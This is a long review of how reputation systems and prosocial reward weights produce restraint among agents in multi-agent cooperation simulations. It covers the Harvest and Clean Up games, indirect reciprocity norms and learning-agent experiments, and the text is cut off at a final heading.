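# Reputation and prosocial restraint in multi-agent simulations

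## What do reputation, restraint and prosocial weight mean in a simulated population?

Multi-agent simulations place several artificial agents in a shared environment and record how they treat one another. A standard setting for studying cooperation is an orchard, where agents move around a small grid and earn one point for each apple they pick. A picked apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. An agent that picks every apple in its area does well for a short while, but nothing grows there again, so the more careful agents lose out too.

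In a simulated population, restraint means forgoing an available gain, such as the last apple in a patch, because taking it would harm the group. Modellers have two main ways to produce it. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that others can use when deciding how to treat it, so a greedy agent may lose more from how others treat it than it gains by taking the apple. Prosocial weight is how much the rewards of others count in an agent's own objective. An agent with a high enough weight leaves the apple even if no other agent would ever find out.

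### Social dilemmas

The orchard is a social dilemma because each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of villagers who share a forest. Each villager profits from every extra tree they cut, but the forest degrades if they all log freely. Another example in the paper is farmers who routinely give antibiotics to livestock, which helps the farmer but breeds resistance for everyone else.

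An agent that foresees the depletion of a shared orchard still has a reason to keep taking apples. If it holds back, it loses the apple and still suffers from whatever the others take, so taking is usually the better choice no matter what they do. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument. It also reports that, as a control, an agent with the orchard to itself learned to harvest sustainably, so the overharvesting comes from sharing.

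Two small games reduce the problem to simple arithmetic. One is the donation game, in which a player can give up c points so that another gains b points, where b is larger than c. Suppose c = 1 and b = 3, and both players choose whether to donate. If both donate, each ends with 2 points. If neither donates, each ends with 0. If only one donates, the donor loses 1 and the other gains 3. Refusing leaves a player exactly c points better off whatever the other does, but when both refuse, each ends with 2 points fewer than if both had donated.

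The linear public goods game extends this to a group of n. Everyone starts with 1 and contributes some amount c_i between 0 and 1 to a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by r and splits it equally, so agent i receives

1 − c_i + (r/n) × (total contributions), with r between 1 and n.

With five players and r = 3, each unit contributed produces 3 units for the group but returns only 0.6 to the contributor. Each player ends with 3 units if everyone contributes everything, and keeps 1 if nobody contributes. A free-rider among four full contributors gets 3.4, which is 0.4 more than they would get by contributing too.

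### Harvest and Clean Up

These games leave out time and space. An agent just picks "pay" or "refuse", whereas a fisher has to find the fish, notice that stocks are falling and decide again tomorrow. Two grid games add time and space, and much of the work with learning agents uses at least one of them.

Harvest is a commons, a shared resource that every use depletes and that agents cannot easily keep each other from using. Perolat and colleagues introduced the game, and *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the five-player version described here. An apple gives a reward of 1. At each time step, an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares: zero with none, 0.005 with one, 0.02 with two and 0.05 with three or more. Regrowth therefore takes about 200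 steps on average with one apple nearby and about 20 with three or more. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a thinned-out patch has time to recover if the agents leave it alone, but a patch stripped bare stays bare until the next episode. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from another agent and 1 from the shooter.

Clean Up models a public good, which individuals must give something up to provide and everyone can enjoy. Apples grow in an orchard fed by a river some distance away. Apple growth slows as waste builds up in the river, and stops when waste covers 40 per cent of the water. Each episode starts past that point, so no one can eat until an agent leaves the orchard to clean. While that agent is cleaning, the others can pick the apples that its work has made possible. The fining beam is the same as in Harvest.

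Restraint in Harvest means holding back from picking, while in Clean Up it means giving up picking time to clean. One agent cleaning alone may not be enough. In the seven-player version used by Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, pollution falls only when at least two agents clean at once.

The name "Harvest" also refers to several different environments, so scores from one version can't be compared directly with scores from another. Perolat and colleagues used twelve agents, faster regrowth and a beam that removes its target for 25 steps instead of fining it. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, arranged the apples in separate patches, each of which stops regrowing permanently once its last apple is eaten. They call that last apple an "endangered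 apple" and can measure restraint directly by counting how many of these an agent eats.

### Reputation, status and concern for others

Reputation differs from status, which is an agent's rank relative to others. A good record often brings higher rank, but every agent in an orchard can have a good record at the same time, whereas one agent can rise in status only if another falls. Status brings deference or better partners. An agent might gain it by being conspicuously generous or by collecting more apples than its neighbours, so a desire for status does not by itself encourage restraint. *Modelling the Social Complexity of Reputation and Status Dynamics*, published on CoMSES Net, provides the code for a 2019 handbook chapter by André Grow and Andreas Flache on agent-based models of both.

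A second confusion, about why an agent shows restraint, matters more for reading the experiments. Suppose two agents each leave the last apple in a patch. One has a prosocial weight, so its own objective counts the loss to the others. The other is entirely selfish but plays in a group that shuns agents with bad records. They behave identically, so counting apples cannot distinguish them.

Changing what agents can see of each other's actions will help distinguish restraint based on reputation from restraint based on prosocial weight. If agents can no longer tell who took which apple, reputation-based restraint should fade once they have adapted, while restraint based on prosocial weight should remain. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between the field's methods, putting "other-regarding preferences" in one class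 and "reputation and norms" in another. It also describes Clean Up experiments that compare identifiable players with anonymous ones.

Reputation and prosocial weight are less cleanly separated in code than on paper. Some reputation models for learning agents add a term to the agent's reward that penalises it for contributing less than the group average. This is a kind of built-in preference, but it concerns conduct rather than anyone's welfare. Fines and binding contracts can also produce restraint without any record of past behaviour or concern for others. If an experiment leaves the fining beam switched on, researchers also have to rule out fines as the explanation for restraint.

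### Three scales of prosocial weight

Prosocial weight needs a number, and researchers have used several kinds. The plainest is a weight a on every other agent's reward. Agent i then maximises

R_i + a × (sum of the other agents' rewards),

where R_i is its own reward. At a = 0 the agent is selfish. At a = 1 it counts each other agent equally with itself.

The self-interest share, s, starts from a different picture. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents, who do the same. Agent i ends up with

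s × R_i + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) × (sum of the other agents' rewards).

At s = 1 nobody shares anything. At s = 1/n everyone receives the group average, which amounts to a team reward.

The two scales convert exactly. Dividing the second expression by s changes the size of the agent's payoff but not which action is best, and what remains has the form of the first expression with

a = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s).

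In a group of five with s = 0.4, this gives a = 0.6/(4 × 0.4) = 0.375. The agent gives away most of what it earns, but it still gives each of the others little more than a third of the weight it gives itself, because four agents share the gift. For a fixed s, a falls as the group grows. An agent that keeps half its reward has a = 1 in a pair, 0.25 in a group of five and about 0.17 in a group of seven. Willis and colleagues chose values for their experiments by the ratio of what an agent keeps of its own reward to what it receives of a co-player's, which equals 1/a. The ratios ran from 20:1 down to 1:1.

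In the scheme Willis and colleagues propose, agents sign a contract to exchange rewards, and each still cares only about the reward it ends up with, so s is not intended as a measure of kindness. They object in the 2023 paper that designers often add prosocial terms without explaining where the extra reward comes from, and that a self-interested agent may have no reason to accept these terms. This objection is fair if the agents belong to different owners, but the source of the weight makes no difference when predicting what an agent does once the game starts.

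Social value orientation, or SVO, comes from social psychology and uses an angle. McKee and colleagues compute the angle whose tangent is the average reward of the others divided by the agent's own reward. If the others earn nothing the angle is 0°, if they earn on average what the agent earns it is 45°, and if the agent alone earns nothing it is 90°. Each agent has a target angle, and its objective is

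own reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|,

where w sets how hard the agent pursues the target. They used w = 0.2 in their Harvest variant and 0.1 in Clean Up.

This is a preference about how rewards are divided, and it cannot be converted into *a*. An agent with a target of 45° is exactly on target when it earns 10 and the others also average 10. If each of the others then gains 5 points at no cost to anyone, the observed angle rises to about 56° and the agent's objective falls, although an agent with any positive *a* would count the change as a gain. The two also differ at zero, because the formula penalises a 0° agent whenever its neighbours do well, while an agent with *a* = 0 is indifferent to them.

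| Scale | All to self | Equal | All to others | Where "equal" falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight a | 0 | 1 | no finite value | top end of the usual 0–1 range |
| Self-interest share s | 1 | 1/n | 0 | bottom end of the usual 1/n–1 range |
| SVO angle | 0° | 45° | 90° | the middle |

The last column is easy to misread because the meaning of an "intermediate" prosocial weight depends on the scale. The midpoint of the SVO scale corresponds to an equal split, while the midpoint of the a scale describes an agent that gives everyone else half weight. The experiments bear on the common suggestion that an intermediate weight serves a group best, but two studies could both report that "the middle" works best and be recommending quite different agents.

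### Kinds of simulation

In evolutionary models, each agent follows a fixed strategy for life, such as "help unless the other player has a bad record", so it doesn't need to learn. Strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies in the next generation, and the modeller tracks which ones take over. The games are simple enough that researchers can often check the result with algebra. Much of the theory of indirect reciprocity (helping those who have helped others) is based on models like these.

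In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, each adjusting its behaviour by trial and error to raise its own reward. Harvest and Clean Up belong to this family. A new agent moves at random and has to discover how to reach an apple, aim a beam or clean a river before restraint becomes relevant. This makes failures hard to interpret, because an agent that looks selfish may not have learned which behaviour benefits it most. Willis and colleagues' 2025 paper gives an example from a third game, in which a red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it and a green one gives 2 points shared among all five players. Eating either kind makes more of that colour grow. Green gave even a selfish agent more reward in the long run, but agents trained directly on the five-player game did not learn this and ate almost nothing but red. Agents that first trained alone, with other players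 added gradually, did learn it.

In a language-model simulation, the researcher describes the situation in words to an existing language model and treats its reply as the move. The model isn't trained in the game, so whatever it does about reputation or sharing comes from its earlier training, much of it on human writing, and from the wording of the prompt. The approach is new. In 2023, Du and colleagues gave it one paragraph in their discussion of future directions.

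### Measuring how a group does

Collective return is the sum of all agents' rewards in an episode. Nearly every study reports it, but some divide it by the number of agents or time steps, so raw figures from different studies should be compared with care. It doesn't show how rewards are distributed. Suppose five agents collect 100 apples. The collective return is 100 whether each agent takes 20 or one takes them all. Median return, the reward of the middle agent, is 20 in the first case and 0 in the second, so McKee and colleagues report it alongside the total.

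Equality puts the same difference on a scale. It is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' standard index of inequality:

1 − (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all ordered pairs) / (2n × sum of all R_i).

The even split scores 1. The lowest possible score for n agents with non-negative returns is 1/n, so the one-agent monopoly among five agents scores 0.2. Fines can push returns below zero, and then the score is no longer very meaningful.

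Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that picks apples steadily through a 1,000-step episode scores around 500, and one that strips the orchard evenly over the first 200 steps scores about 100. Beyond these measures, Du and colleagues found little agreement on how to measure cooperation, and most papers add their own counts, such as waste cleaned or endangered apples spared.

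None of the four measures detects restraint directly, and the training history in Perolat and colleagues shows how far they can mislead. The agents began by moving at random and did fairly well. As they got better at picking apples, they depleted the orchard, until they were collecting less than half as many per episode as at the start. Collective return and sustainability then recovered to slightly above their starting levels. This happened because the agents had learned to shoot each other with the time-out beam rather than to hold back, which left fewer of them in the orchard at any moment and gave the apples time to regrow.

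## How can a record of past conduct make restraint pay?

In the donation game, a donor gives up c points so that a recipient gains b. If the two never meet again, any reward for the donor has to come from another agent.

Indirect reciprocity rewards restraint through reputation. When a donor helps or refuses, other agents see it or hear about it later, and they update the donor's reputation according to the population's assessment rule. When the donor next needs help, its new partner checks that reputation before deciding whether to give. Helping takes c from the donor now but improves its chance of receiving b later, so even a selfish agent can have a reason to help.

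### Being known and caring

The quality of information this requires is easy to work out. Suppose there are two types of agent. Helpers give to everyone except partners they know to be defectors, and defectors never give. Let q be the probability that an agent knows its partner's reputation, and let each pair play once in each direction. In a population of helpers, a helper gives c and receives b, so it earns b − c. A lone defector gives nothing and receives b only from partners that don't recognise it, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* sets out the same payoffs for two-player dilemmas in general. Helpers stay ahead if

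b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a helper earns 2. A defector earns 1.5 if partners recognise it half the time, so it does worse than the helpers. If they recognise it one time in five, it earns 2.4 and defection spreads. Helpers and defectors earn the same when partners recognise defectors a third of the time (q = 1/3).

Now remove the reputations and give the donor a prosocial weight a. Its objective counts a donation as a loss of c and a gain of a × b, so it helps if

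ab − c > 0, or a > c/b.

The threshold is again one third, so being known and caring can have the same effect. An agent will help if others know its record more than a third of the time, or if it gives its partner more than a third of the weight it gives itself. On the self-interest scale, the second condition means keeping less than three quarters of its own reward in a pair. Hamilton's rule, the biological condition for altruism among relatives, has the same form, with genetic relatedness in place of the weight a.

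The two thresholds match, but the agents need different things from their neighbours. An agent with a = 0.5 helps even if everyone around it defects, whereas a good reputation is worth something only if enough others reward it. Suppose helpers make up a fraction x of the population. They gain from meeting each other, and they lose c whenever they fail to recognise a defector. They out-earn defectors only if

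x > (1 − q)c / (q(b − c)).

In the example, this threshold is (1 − q)/(2q). At q = 0.5, helpers must make up more than half the population, while at q = 0.9 about 6 per cent is enough. So q > c/b is the condition for keeping cooperation that already exists, but starting it from a few helpers takes much better information.

Caring has a different weakness, which is that selection can eliminate it. In a population of agents with a caring weight of a = 0.5 and no reputations, everyone helps and earns 2, but a newcomer with a = 0 earns 3. If successful strategies leave more copies, the newcomer's descendants take over. Reputation protects helpers because others stop giving to the newcomer once they know its record. The problem doesn't arise if a designer sets the weight and no selection follows.

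### Which refusals should count against an agent?

The derivation assumes that agents who know a partner's reputation know whether that partner is a defector. A record of conduct is less informative, because a refusal may come from a defector or from a helper whose partner was a defector.

Image scoring, the simplest assessment rule, raises an agent's reputation when it gives and lowers it when it refuses, whatever the reason. *Indirect Reciprocity with Contagious Reputation in Large-Scale Small-World Networks* (Neumann, 2020) describes the 1998 model by Nowak and Sigmund that made the rule famous. Every agent has a public score between −5 and 5 and a fixed strategy, k, between −5 and 6. It gives to any partner whose score is at least k, so an agent with k = −5 always helps and one with k = 6 never does. Giving lowers the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Altruism could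 survive in this model in populations of up to 100 agents.

Image scoring penalizes helpers for refusing defectors. Suppose Y is a defector with a bad record, and X and Z are helpers that give only to agents with good records. If X refuses to help Y, X gets a bad record too, so Z refuses X when they meet. Z then also has a bad record, and the next helper it meets will refuse it. If X had helped Y instead, it would have given up 1 point but kept its good record and received 3 points from Z. X therefore does better by helping the defector, and an agent that helps everyone does better than one that discriminates. As unconditional helpers spread, defectors find more agents to exploit.

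The solution is to consider whom the donor refused. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) uses the term "justified punishment" for a refusal that doesn't damage the donor's good reputation because the recipient's reputation was bad. Under the simple standing rule, an agent loses its good reputation only by refusing a recipient with a good one. X can therefore refuse Y and still receive 3 points from Z. Helping Y would also preserve X's reputation, but X would lose 1 point with no added benefit.

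Stern judging is stricter, because a donor with a good record loses it by helping a recipient with a bad one. Consistent standing is equally strict with good donors, but when both agents have bad records, it lets the donor regain a good record by helping, whereas stern judging requires the donor to refuse.

| Donor's act | Image scoring | Simple standing | Consistent standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
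| Any donor helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Any donor refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Good donor refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | good |
| Good donor helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Bad donor helps a bad recipient | good | good | good | bad |
| Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | bad | good |

Simple standing, consistent standing and stern judging all belong to the "leading eight", which Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified by an exhaustive search. The donor and the recipient can each be good or bad, and the donor can help or refuse, which makes eight situations and 256 possible assessment rules. *The Other Side of the Coin* (Glaubitz and Fu, 2024) sets out the verdicts that the leading eight share. Helping a good recipient gives the donor a good reputation and refusing one gives it a bad reputation, whatever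 its previous reputation, and a good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good. This settles five of the eight situations. The other three can go either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) explain that the cooperation rate approaches 100 per cent when everyone in a population follows one of these rules and agrees on reputations. They work out every stable norm for populations with shared reputations, allowing for several kinds of error and for extra actions such as costly punishment.

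### Slips and disagreements

Agents in these models sometimes intend to help and fail. Under image scoring, one such failure between two good agents can set off a long chain of refusals, because each agent that refuses someone with a bad record gets a bad record itself. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* credits Leimar and Hammerstein, and Panchanathan and Boyd, with the objection that image scoring can't stabilise cooperation once agents make these errors. Standing and stern judging prevent the chain, because others can refuse the agent that failed without harming their own records. That agent restores its record by helping the next good agent it meets.

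But this works only if agents agree about who is bad. If Z hasn't heard that Y is a defector, Z assumes Y is good and thinks worse of X for refusing to cooperate with Y. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, point out that earlier models let players lack information about reputations but overlooked that observers can lack it too. Each agent is sometimes a player and sometimes an observer, so missing information can distort its judgements as well as its choices.

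In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues tested all of the leading eight strategies in a simulation where each of 50 agents kept its own list of who was good and who was bad. Each bystander had a 90 per cent chance of seeing any given interaction, and observers misread 5 per cent of the acts they saw. The benefit to the recipient of help was five times the cost to the helper. Each leading-eight strategy competed separately against agents that always helped and agents that always defected, and agents tended to copy others who earned more. The table gives the long-run share of each named strategy.

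| Strategy tested | Its share | Defectors' share |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| Judging | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Staying | 24.4% | 70.1% |
| Simple standing | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Stern judging | 0.0% | 100.0% |

These figures are the shares of the population using each strategy, which can differ a lot from cooperation rates. Half the population used "Judging", for example, but these players came to regard everyone as bad and never helped. Even with consistent standing, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent when Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the chance of observation.

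Stern judging does so badly because observers who disagree about one agent also disagree about everyone who deals with it. Suppose two observers disagree about whether Y is good. If X refuses to help Y, the observer who thinks Y is bad approves of X and the other doesn't. If X helps Y, their verdicts are swapped. In the simulations, agents using stern judging ended up with random opinions of one another. Simple standing spreads less disagreement because helping always earns approval. Image scoring spreads none of this kind because it doesn't take the recipient's reputation into account. Adding that information repairs image scoring, but it also allows one mistaken opinion to produce others.

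Simple standing failed for another reason. Under this rule, a defector gains a good reputation by refusing to help another agent with a bad one. Hilbe and colleagues ran a population with equal numbers of defectors, unconditional helpers and agents using the rule under test. Agents using simple standing regarded defectors as good 31 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for stern judging, which is no better than chance. Once defectors are common, they can regain good reputations just by refusing to help each other. Consistent standing prevents this by requiring an agent with a bad reputation to help someone before it can recover.

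Stable cooperation is still possible when opinions are private, and Glaubitz and Fu cite later work that found it. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces the good-or-bad label with a graded score and a threshold, so one misread act doesn't necessarily turn a good reputation into a bad one.

Gossip can also help by bringing opinions back into agreement. In Glaubitz and Fu's model, one observer watches each interaction and shares its verdict with the whole population. The verdict may be wrong, but it can't start a disagreement because everyone adopts it. The model also lets the recipient's reputation change after an interaction. Under its "forgiving" norms, a bad agent becomes good again when a good agent refuses to help it. This raises cooperation because agents that lose their good reputation regain it sooner, but it also gives a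 good reputation to defectors that have never helped anyone.

Forgiving norms therefore resist defectors only if the share of updates that concern donors exceeds roughly c/b. This restates the earlier condition, because a defector has a bad reputation for about that share of the time. "Unforgiving" norms resist defectors even when the benefit of helping is smaller, but they produce somewhat less cooperation.

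### Large populations and small ones

In a town of 20,000, an agent will probably know nothing about a random stranger it meets. If q falls below c/b, reputation can no longer deter defectors. Neumann notes that earlier simulations rarely had more than 1,000 to 2,000 agents, and that in most of them every agent knew every other agent's score.

In Neumann's own model, news spreads like an infection. After each donation or refusal, the recipient updates its opinion of the donor. Each of the recipient's neighbours then has a 50 per cent chance of hearing about it, and each neighbour of those who heard has a 25 per cent chance. Agents judge by image scoring, but each has its own opinion of the others. A donation reduces the donor's payoff by 1 and increases the recipient's by 2. The agents play ten rounds, after which strategies replicate according to their success, and the process repeats for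 100 generations.

The network's structure matters more than its size. Neumann starts with a ring of agents linked to their nearest neighbours, then rewires a fraction p of the links at random. When p is low, neighbourhoods stay tight, and an agent's next partner has probably heard about its last act. With 300 agents and p = 0.1, all twelve strategies survived in roughly equal numbers. At p = 0.2, the altruistic ones began to die out after about 20 generations. In an example run with 300 agents, each had formed opinions of about 65 others on average, and in a network of 20,000 the average was only about 72. The value of q depends on how well neighbours know each other, which hardly changes when more neighbourhoods are added.

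With 20,000 agents and p = 0.05, unconditional helpers made up 8.1 per cent of the population after 100 generations and unconditional defectors 8.4 per cent. An equal split between twelve strategies would be 8.3 per cent each. Altruism survived but did not spread. The near-tie is weak evidence of how well altruists scored, because Neumann's pseudo-code passes each strategy's average score through an inverse logit function before calculating its share of the next generation. This flattens large differences. Scores of 4 and 8 become 0.982 and 0.9997, so the strategy with half the score would leave almost as many copies.

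When bad gossip spread more readily than good gossip, the results barely changed. Altruistic strategies survived up to about p = 0.4 when agents were more likely to believe others who already shared their opinion of the donor. They did much worse when the network stayed in place between generations and offspring took over their parents' positions.

The effect of reputation is also harder to isolate in small populations, because agents can rely on their own memories of a partner. Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, let strategies based on reputation compete with tit-for-tat, which repays partners according to their last behavior. Both persisted at intermediate group sizes. The five agents in a Harvest game meet repeatedly, so their restraint could come from direct retaliation even if none of them uses third-party information.

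### Groups with one bad member

Harvest also differs from the donation game because an agent's restraint benefits everyone in the orchard at once, whatever their records. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, using a three-player public goods game with multiplier R in which each agent contributes 1 or nothing. An assessment rule for this game has to cover groups in which an agent's two partners are both good, both bad, or one of each.

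One study searched all 262,144 combinations of an assessment rule and a behavioural strategy. A combination passed if agents cooperated and no rare alternative strategy could earn more. With R = 2 and error rates of 2 per cent, 656 combinations passed. At R = 1.1, where contributing produces little for the group, only 128 remained, and these also kept payoffs above 90 per cent of the maximum.

Wei and colleagues summarise what the 128 rules share as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Agents contribute when both partners have good reputations, and a good agent withholds when exactly one partner has a bad reputation. This settles five of the twelve situations that a three-player rule must cover. The other seven are left open, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules. The same calculation gives the leading eight, where three situations are left open (2³ = 8).

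The payoffs explain why good agents halt when even one partner is bad. With R = 2, three contributors each gain 1 point. A defector among two contributors gains 1.33, so defection spreads if good agents tolerate it. Waiting until both partners are bad would be too late, since new defectors arrive one at a time. Groups with two bad members are rare in a cooperative population, so how agents behave in them makes little difference.

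Good agents give up some of their own payoff when they halt. Two that contribute alongside a defector still gain 0.33 each, and they forgo this together to deny the defector its 1.33. In the donation game, by contrast, a helper that refuses a defector saves c.

The paper's abstract calls the rule necessary and sufficient for cooperation, but the paper's own counts don't support this. At R = 2, 528 of the 656 stable combinations don't follow the rule. The rule's advantage is that it survives when the benefits of cooperation are small. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern with four players, where 2,048 combinations followed the rule and achieved the highest cooperation.

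Following the rule doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In the standard two-player model with shared reputations, the proportion of good agents settles at the same level wherever it starts. For 12 of the 128 three-player combinations, it can settle at either a high level, where most agents are good and contribute, or a low one, where almost everyone is bad and cooperation collapses. If the proportion starts below a tipping point between the two levels, it falls to the lower one.

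All 12 combinations make it too hard for agents with bad reputations to recover. Under the strictest, an agent can regain a good reputation only by contributing in a group whose other two members both have good reputations. It is in such a group 81 per cent of the time if 90 per cent of the population is good, but only 4 per cent of the time if 20 per cent is good. Few agents recover, while errors keep giving others bad reputations.

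The trap can arise when observers make one kind of error much more often than the other. In Wei and colleagues' plotted examples, observers wrongly assign a bad reputation 5 per cent of the time and a good one 0.01 per cent of the time. When they varied this ratio for one set of combinations, the tipping point disappeared once mistaken bad reputations were no more than about 20 times as common as mistaken good ones. Undeserved good reputations make defectors harder to spot in a cooperative population, but they also allow cooperation to recover after it collapses.

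Some group models use reputation differently. In *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) placed agents on a 50 × 50 grid and blended each agent's reputation with those of its neighbours. Agents preferred to copy neighbours with high reputations, and a group's pot grew by a larger factor if its central agent had a high reputation. Cooperation spread even when the basic factor was low, provided both effects were strong. But the modellers assumed that good reputations make groups more productive, so this is not evidence that conditional help can sustain cooperation in groups.

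### What the models assume

Strategies in these models are fixed and spread by copying, so "stable" means only that a rare agent with a different strategy can't do better. It doesn't mean that agents without a strategy would learn to cooperate. Agents that learn to use reputations have to discover the benefit of a good record while the other agents are also still learning.

The modellers also supply the assessment rule. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* observes that standard models give everyone the same norm, although experiments show that people's norms differ. Most of the models reduce a reputation to good or bad, though Neumann's uses an eleven-point score. Wei and colleagues, like Glaubitz and Fu, assume an infinite population in which reputations settle before strategies begin to change.

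An observer in the donation game can also easily tell help from refusal. In an orchard, picking an apple is harmless when the patch is full but destructive when it is nearly empty, so an observer would have to notice how many apples were left before applying any of these rules.

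## Do learning agents restrain themselves when reputations are visible?

An observer in an orchard has to work out how much harm each picked apple does, but a simulation can calculate this and show every agent the result. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski tried this at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, by putting ten selfish learning agents in a copy of Harvest and letting each one see the reputations of nearby agents. Punishing greedy neighbours would have given everyone a reason to hold back, but the agents did not learn to do it.

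### A score with no reward attached

The team rebuilt the Harvest game of Perolat and colleagues, including the time-out beam that agents use to "tag" each other. Each agent saw the part of the board in front of it as separate layers for apples, walls and agents. The team added a layer for reputation scores, which a central program updated at every step. An agent's score fell when it picked an apple and rose when it passed near one without picking it. Isolated apples affected the score most because they matter most for regrowth. A second rule lowered the score of any agent that tagged another.

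The scores had no effect on rewards, so the experiment tests the effect of information alone. Dougherty and colleagues considered rewarding good conduct directly, as Zhu and Kirley did in an earlier model whose agents valued the state of the resource as well as their own wealth. They decided against it because they doubted that anyone could solve real resource problems by persuading people to harvest more sustainably.

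One trial had neither tagging nor reputation scores, one had tagging only, and one had both. Adding the scores made tagging slightly less frequent but barely changed rewards, sustainability or equality. Removing the beam made much more difference than adding the scores. With only one trial of each kind, the small drop in tagging could be chance.

The tagging rule was part of the problem. Dougherty and colleagues had assumed that violence would be associated with poor results for the group, but in their trials tagging raised total rewards, though it made the harvest less sustainable. They quote Perolat and colleagues, whose agents also earned more once tagging had reduced the number of agents in the orchard, although in that study sustainability recovered too. A reputation score that falls with tagging penalizes agents whose tagging raises total rewards, and Dougherty and colleagues suggest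 that other agents may have learned to cooperate with these low-scoring agents anyway.

The tagging rule also has the same flaw as image scoring, which lowers an agent's score as much for a justified refusal to help as for a selfish one. An agent that tagged a greedy neighbour damaged its own record as much as one that tagged a careful neighbour.

The harvesting rule didn't work either. The team saw no clear sign that agents tagged greedy neighbours more often than careful ones. They suspect the ten agents behaved too similarly for the scores to be very useful.

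Even with more varied agents, learning would probably have had trouble getting started. A bad score doesn't harm an agent until its neighbours treat bad scorers worse, and they had little reason to. Tagging any rival removes it for 25 steps and leaves more apples for the others, so a selfish agent can gain by tagging whoever is in range, and checking the score first adds little. But if tagging doesn't depend on scores, an agent gets no reward for sparing the last apple. Evolutionary models avoid this problem because the modeller includes agents that discriminate by reputation from the start.

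### A penalty for cleaning less than the others

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had more success in Clean Up, where they gave agents a reason to care about their own records. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compares the trained agents with groups of people playing the same game. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a new account of why it worked, but reports the same experiment and data, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

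Each agent's reward is what it earns in the game plus a second term, which is never positive:

−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0).

Here c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group average. Each agent has its own α, chosen at random between 2.4 and 3.0, and its own β, between 0.16 and 0.20. The penalty for falling one unit below the average is therefore about 15 times the penalty for rising one unit above it. McKee and colleagues interpret the first part as an aversion to having a worse reputation than one's peers, and the second as an aversion to being exploited.

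The record, c, mostly reflects recent cleaning. At each step, the simulation multiplies c by 0.97 and adds 1 if the agent is cleaning. A step of cleaning loses half its weight after about 23 steps and 95 per cent after 100, while an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

The penalty depends on how an agent's cleaning compares with the group average, so it isn't a prosocial weight and doesn't favour cleaning as such. If nobody cleans, everyone matches the average and nobody is penalised. But when one agent cleans more, the average rises, and the others lose points until they clean too. This gives them a reason to join in, whereas in an ordinary group an agent that cleans alone only helps free-riders.

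The researchers varied how much agents knew about each other. In the identifiable condition, each agent received the cleaning records of all five group members. In the anonymous condition, according to the 2021 paper, each agent received no information about others more than nine squares away. The 2025 paper instead describes the anonymous records as full of noise. Either way, agents in the anonymous condition knew less about how their own cleaning compared with the average.

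In the identifiable condition, each human player had a different colour, and a bar was displayed for each person's contribution. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same, and people saw only their own bar.

The team trained 120 agents for each condition, with 100 million steps of experience per agent, and then tested them in groups of five. The 120 human participants came from a university psychology pool and also played in groups of five. They completed seven episodes in each condition and earned half a penny per point. Half of the groups started with one condition and half with the other.

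| Average per episode | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Humans, identifiable | Humans, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Steps the group spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Territoriality score | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The human version had longer episodes and different growth rates, so only the differences between conditions can usefully be compared. Agents cleaned 41 per cent more and earned 78 per cent more when identifiable than when anonymous. People cleaned 18 per cent more and earned 25 per cent more, so the effect on returns was about three times as large in the agents. Hughes and colleagues write that anonymity "destroys" cooperation for both, which is too strong for the people, because anonymous human groups still did 85 per cent as much cleaning as identifiable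 ones.

Self-interest may explain some of that cleaning. The researchers sorted players into cleaners and free-riders by how long they had cleaned. Players collected an average of 372 apples each when all five cleaned and 110 when nobody did. A lone free-rider among four cleaners got 466, which creates the usual temptation to free-ride. But a lone cleaner among four free-riders got 150, compared with 110 when nobody cleaned, so a player who expects no help may still do better by cleaning.

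### Taking turns at the river

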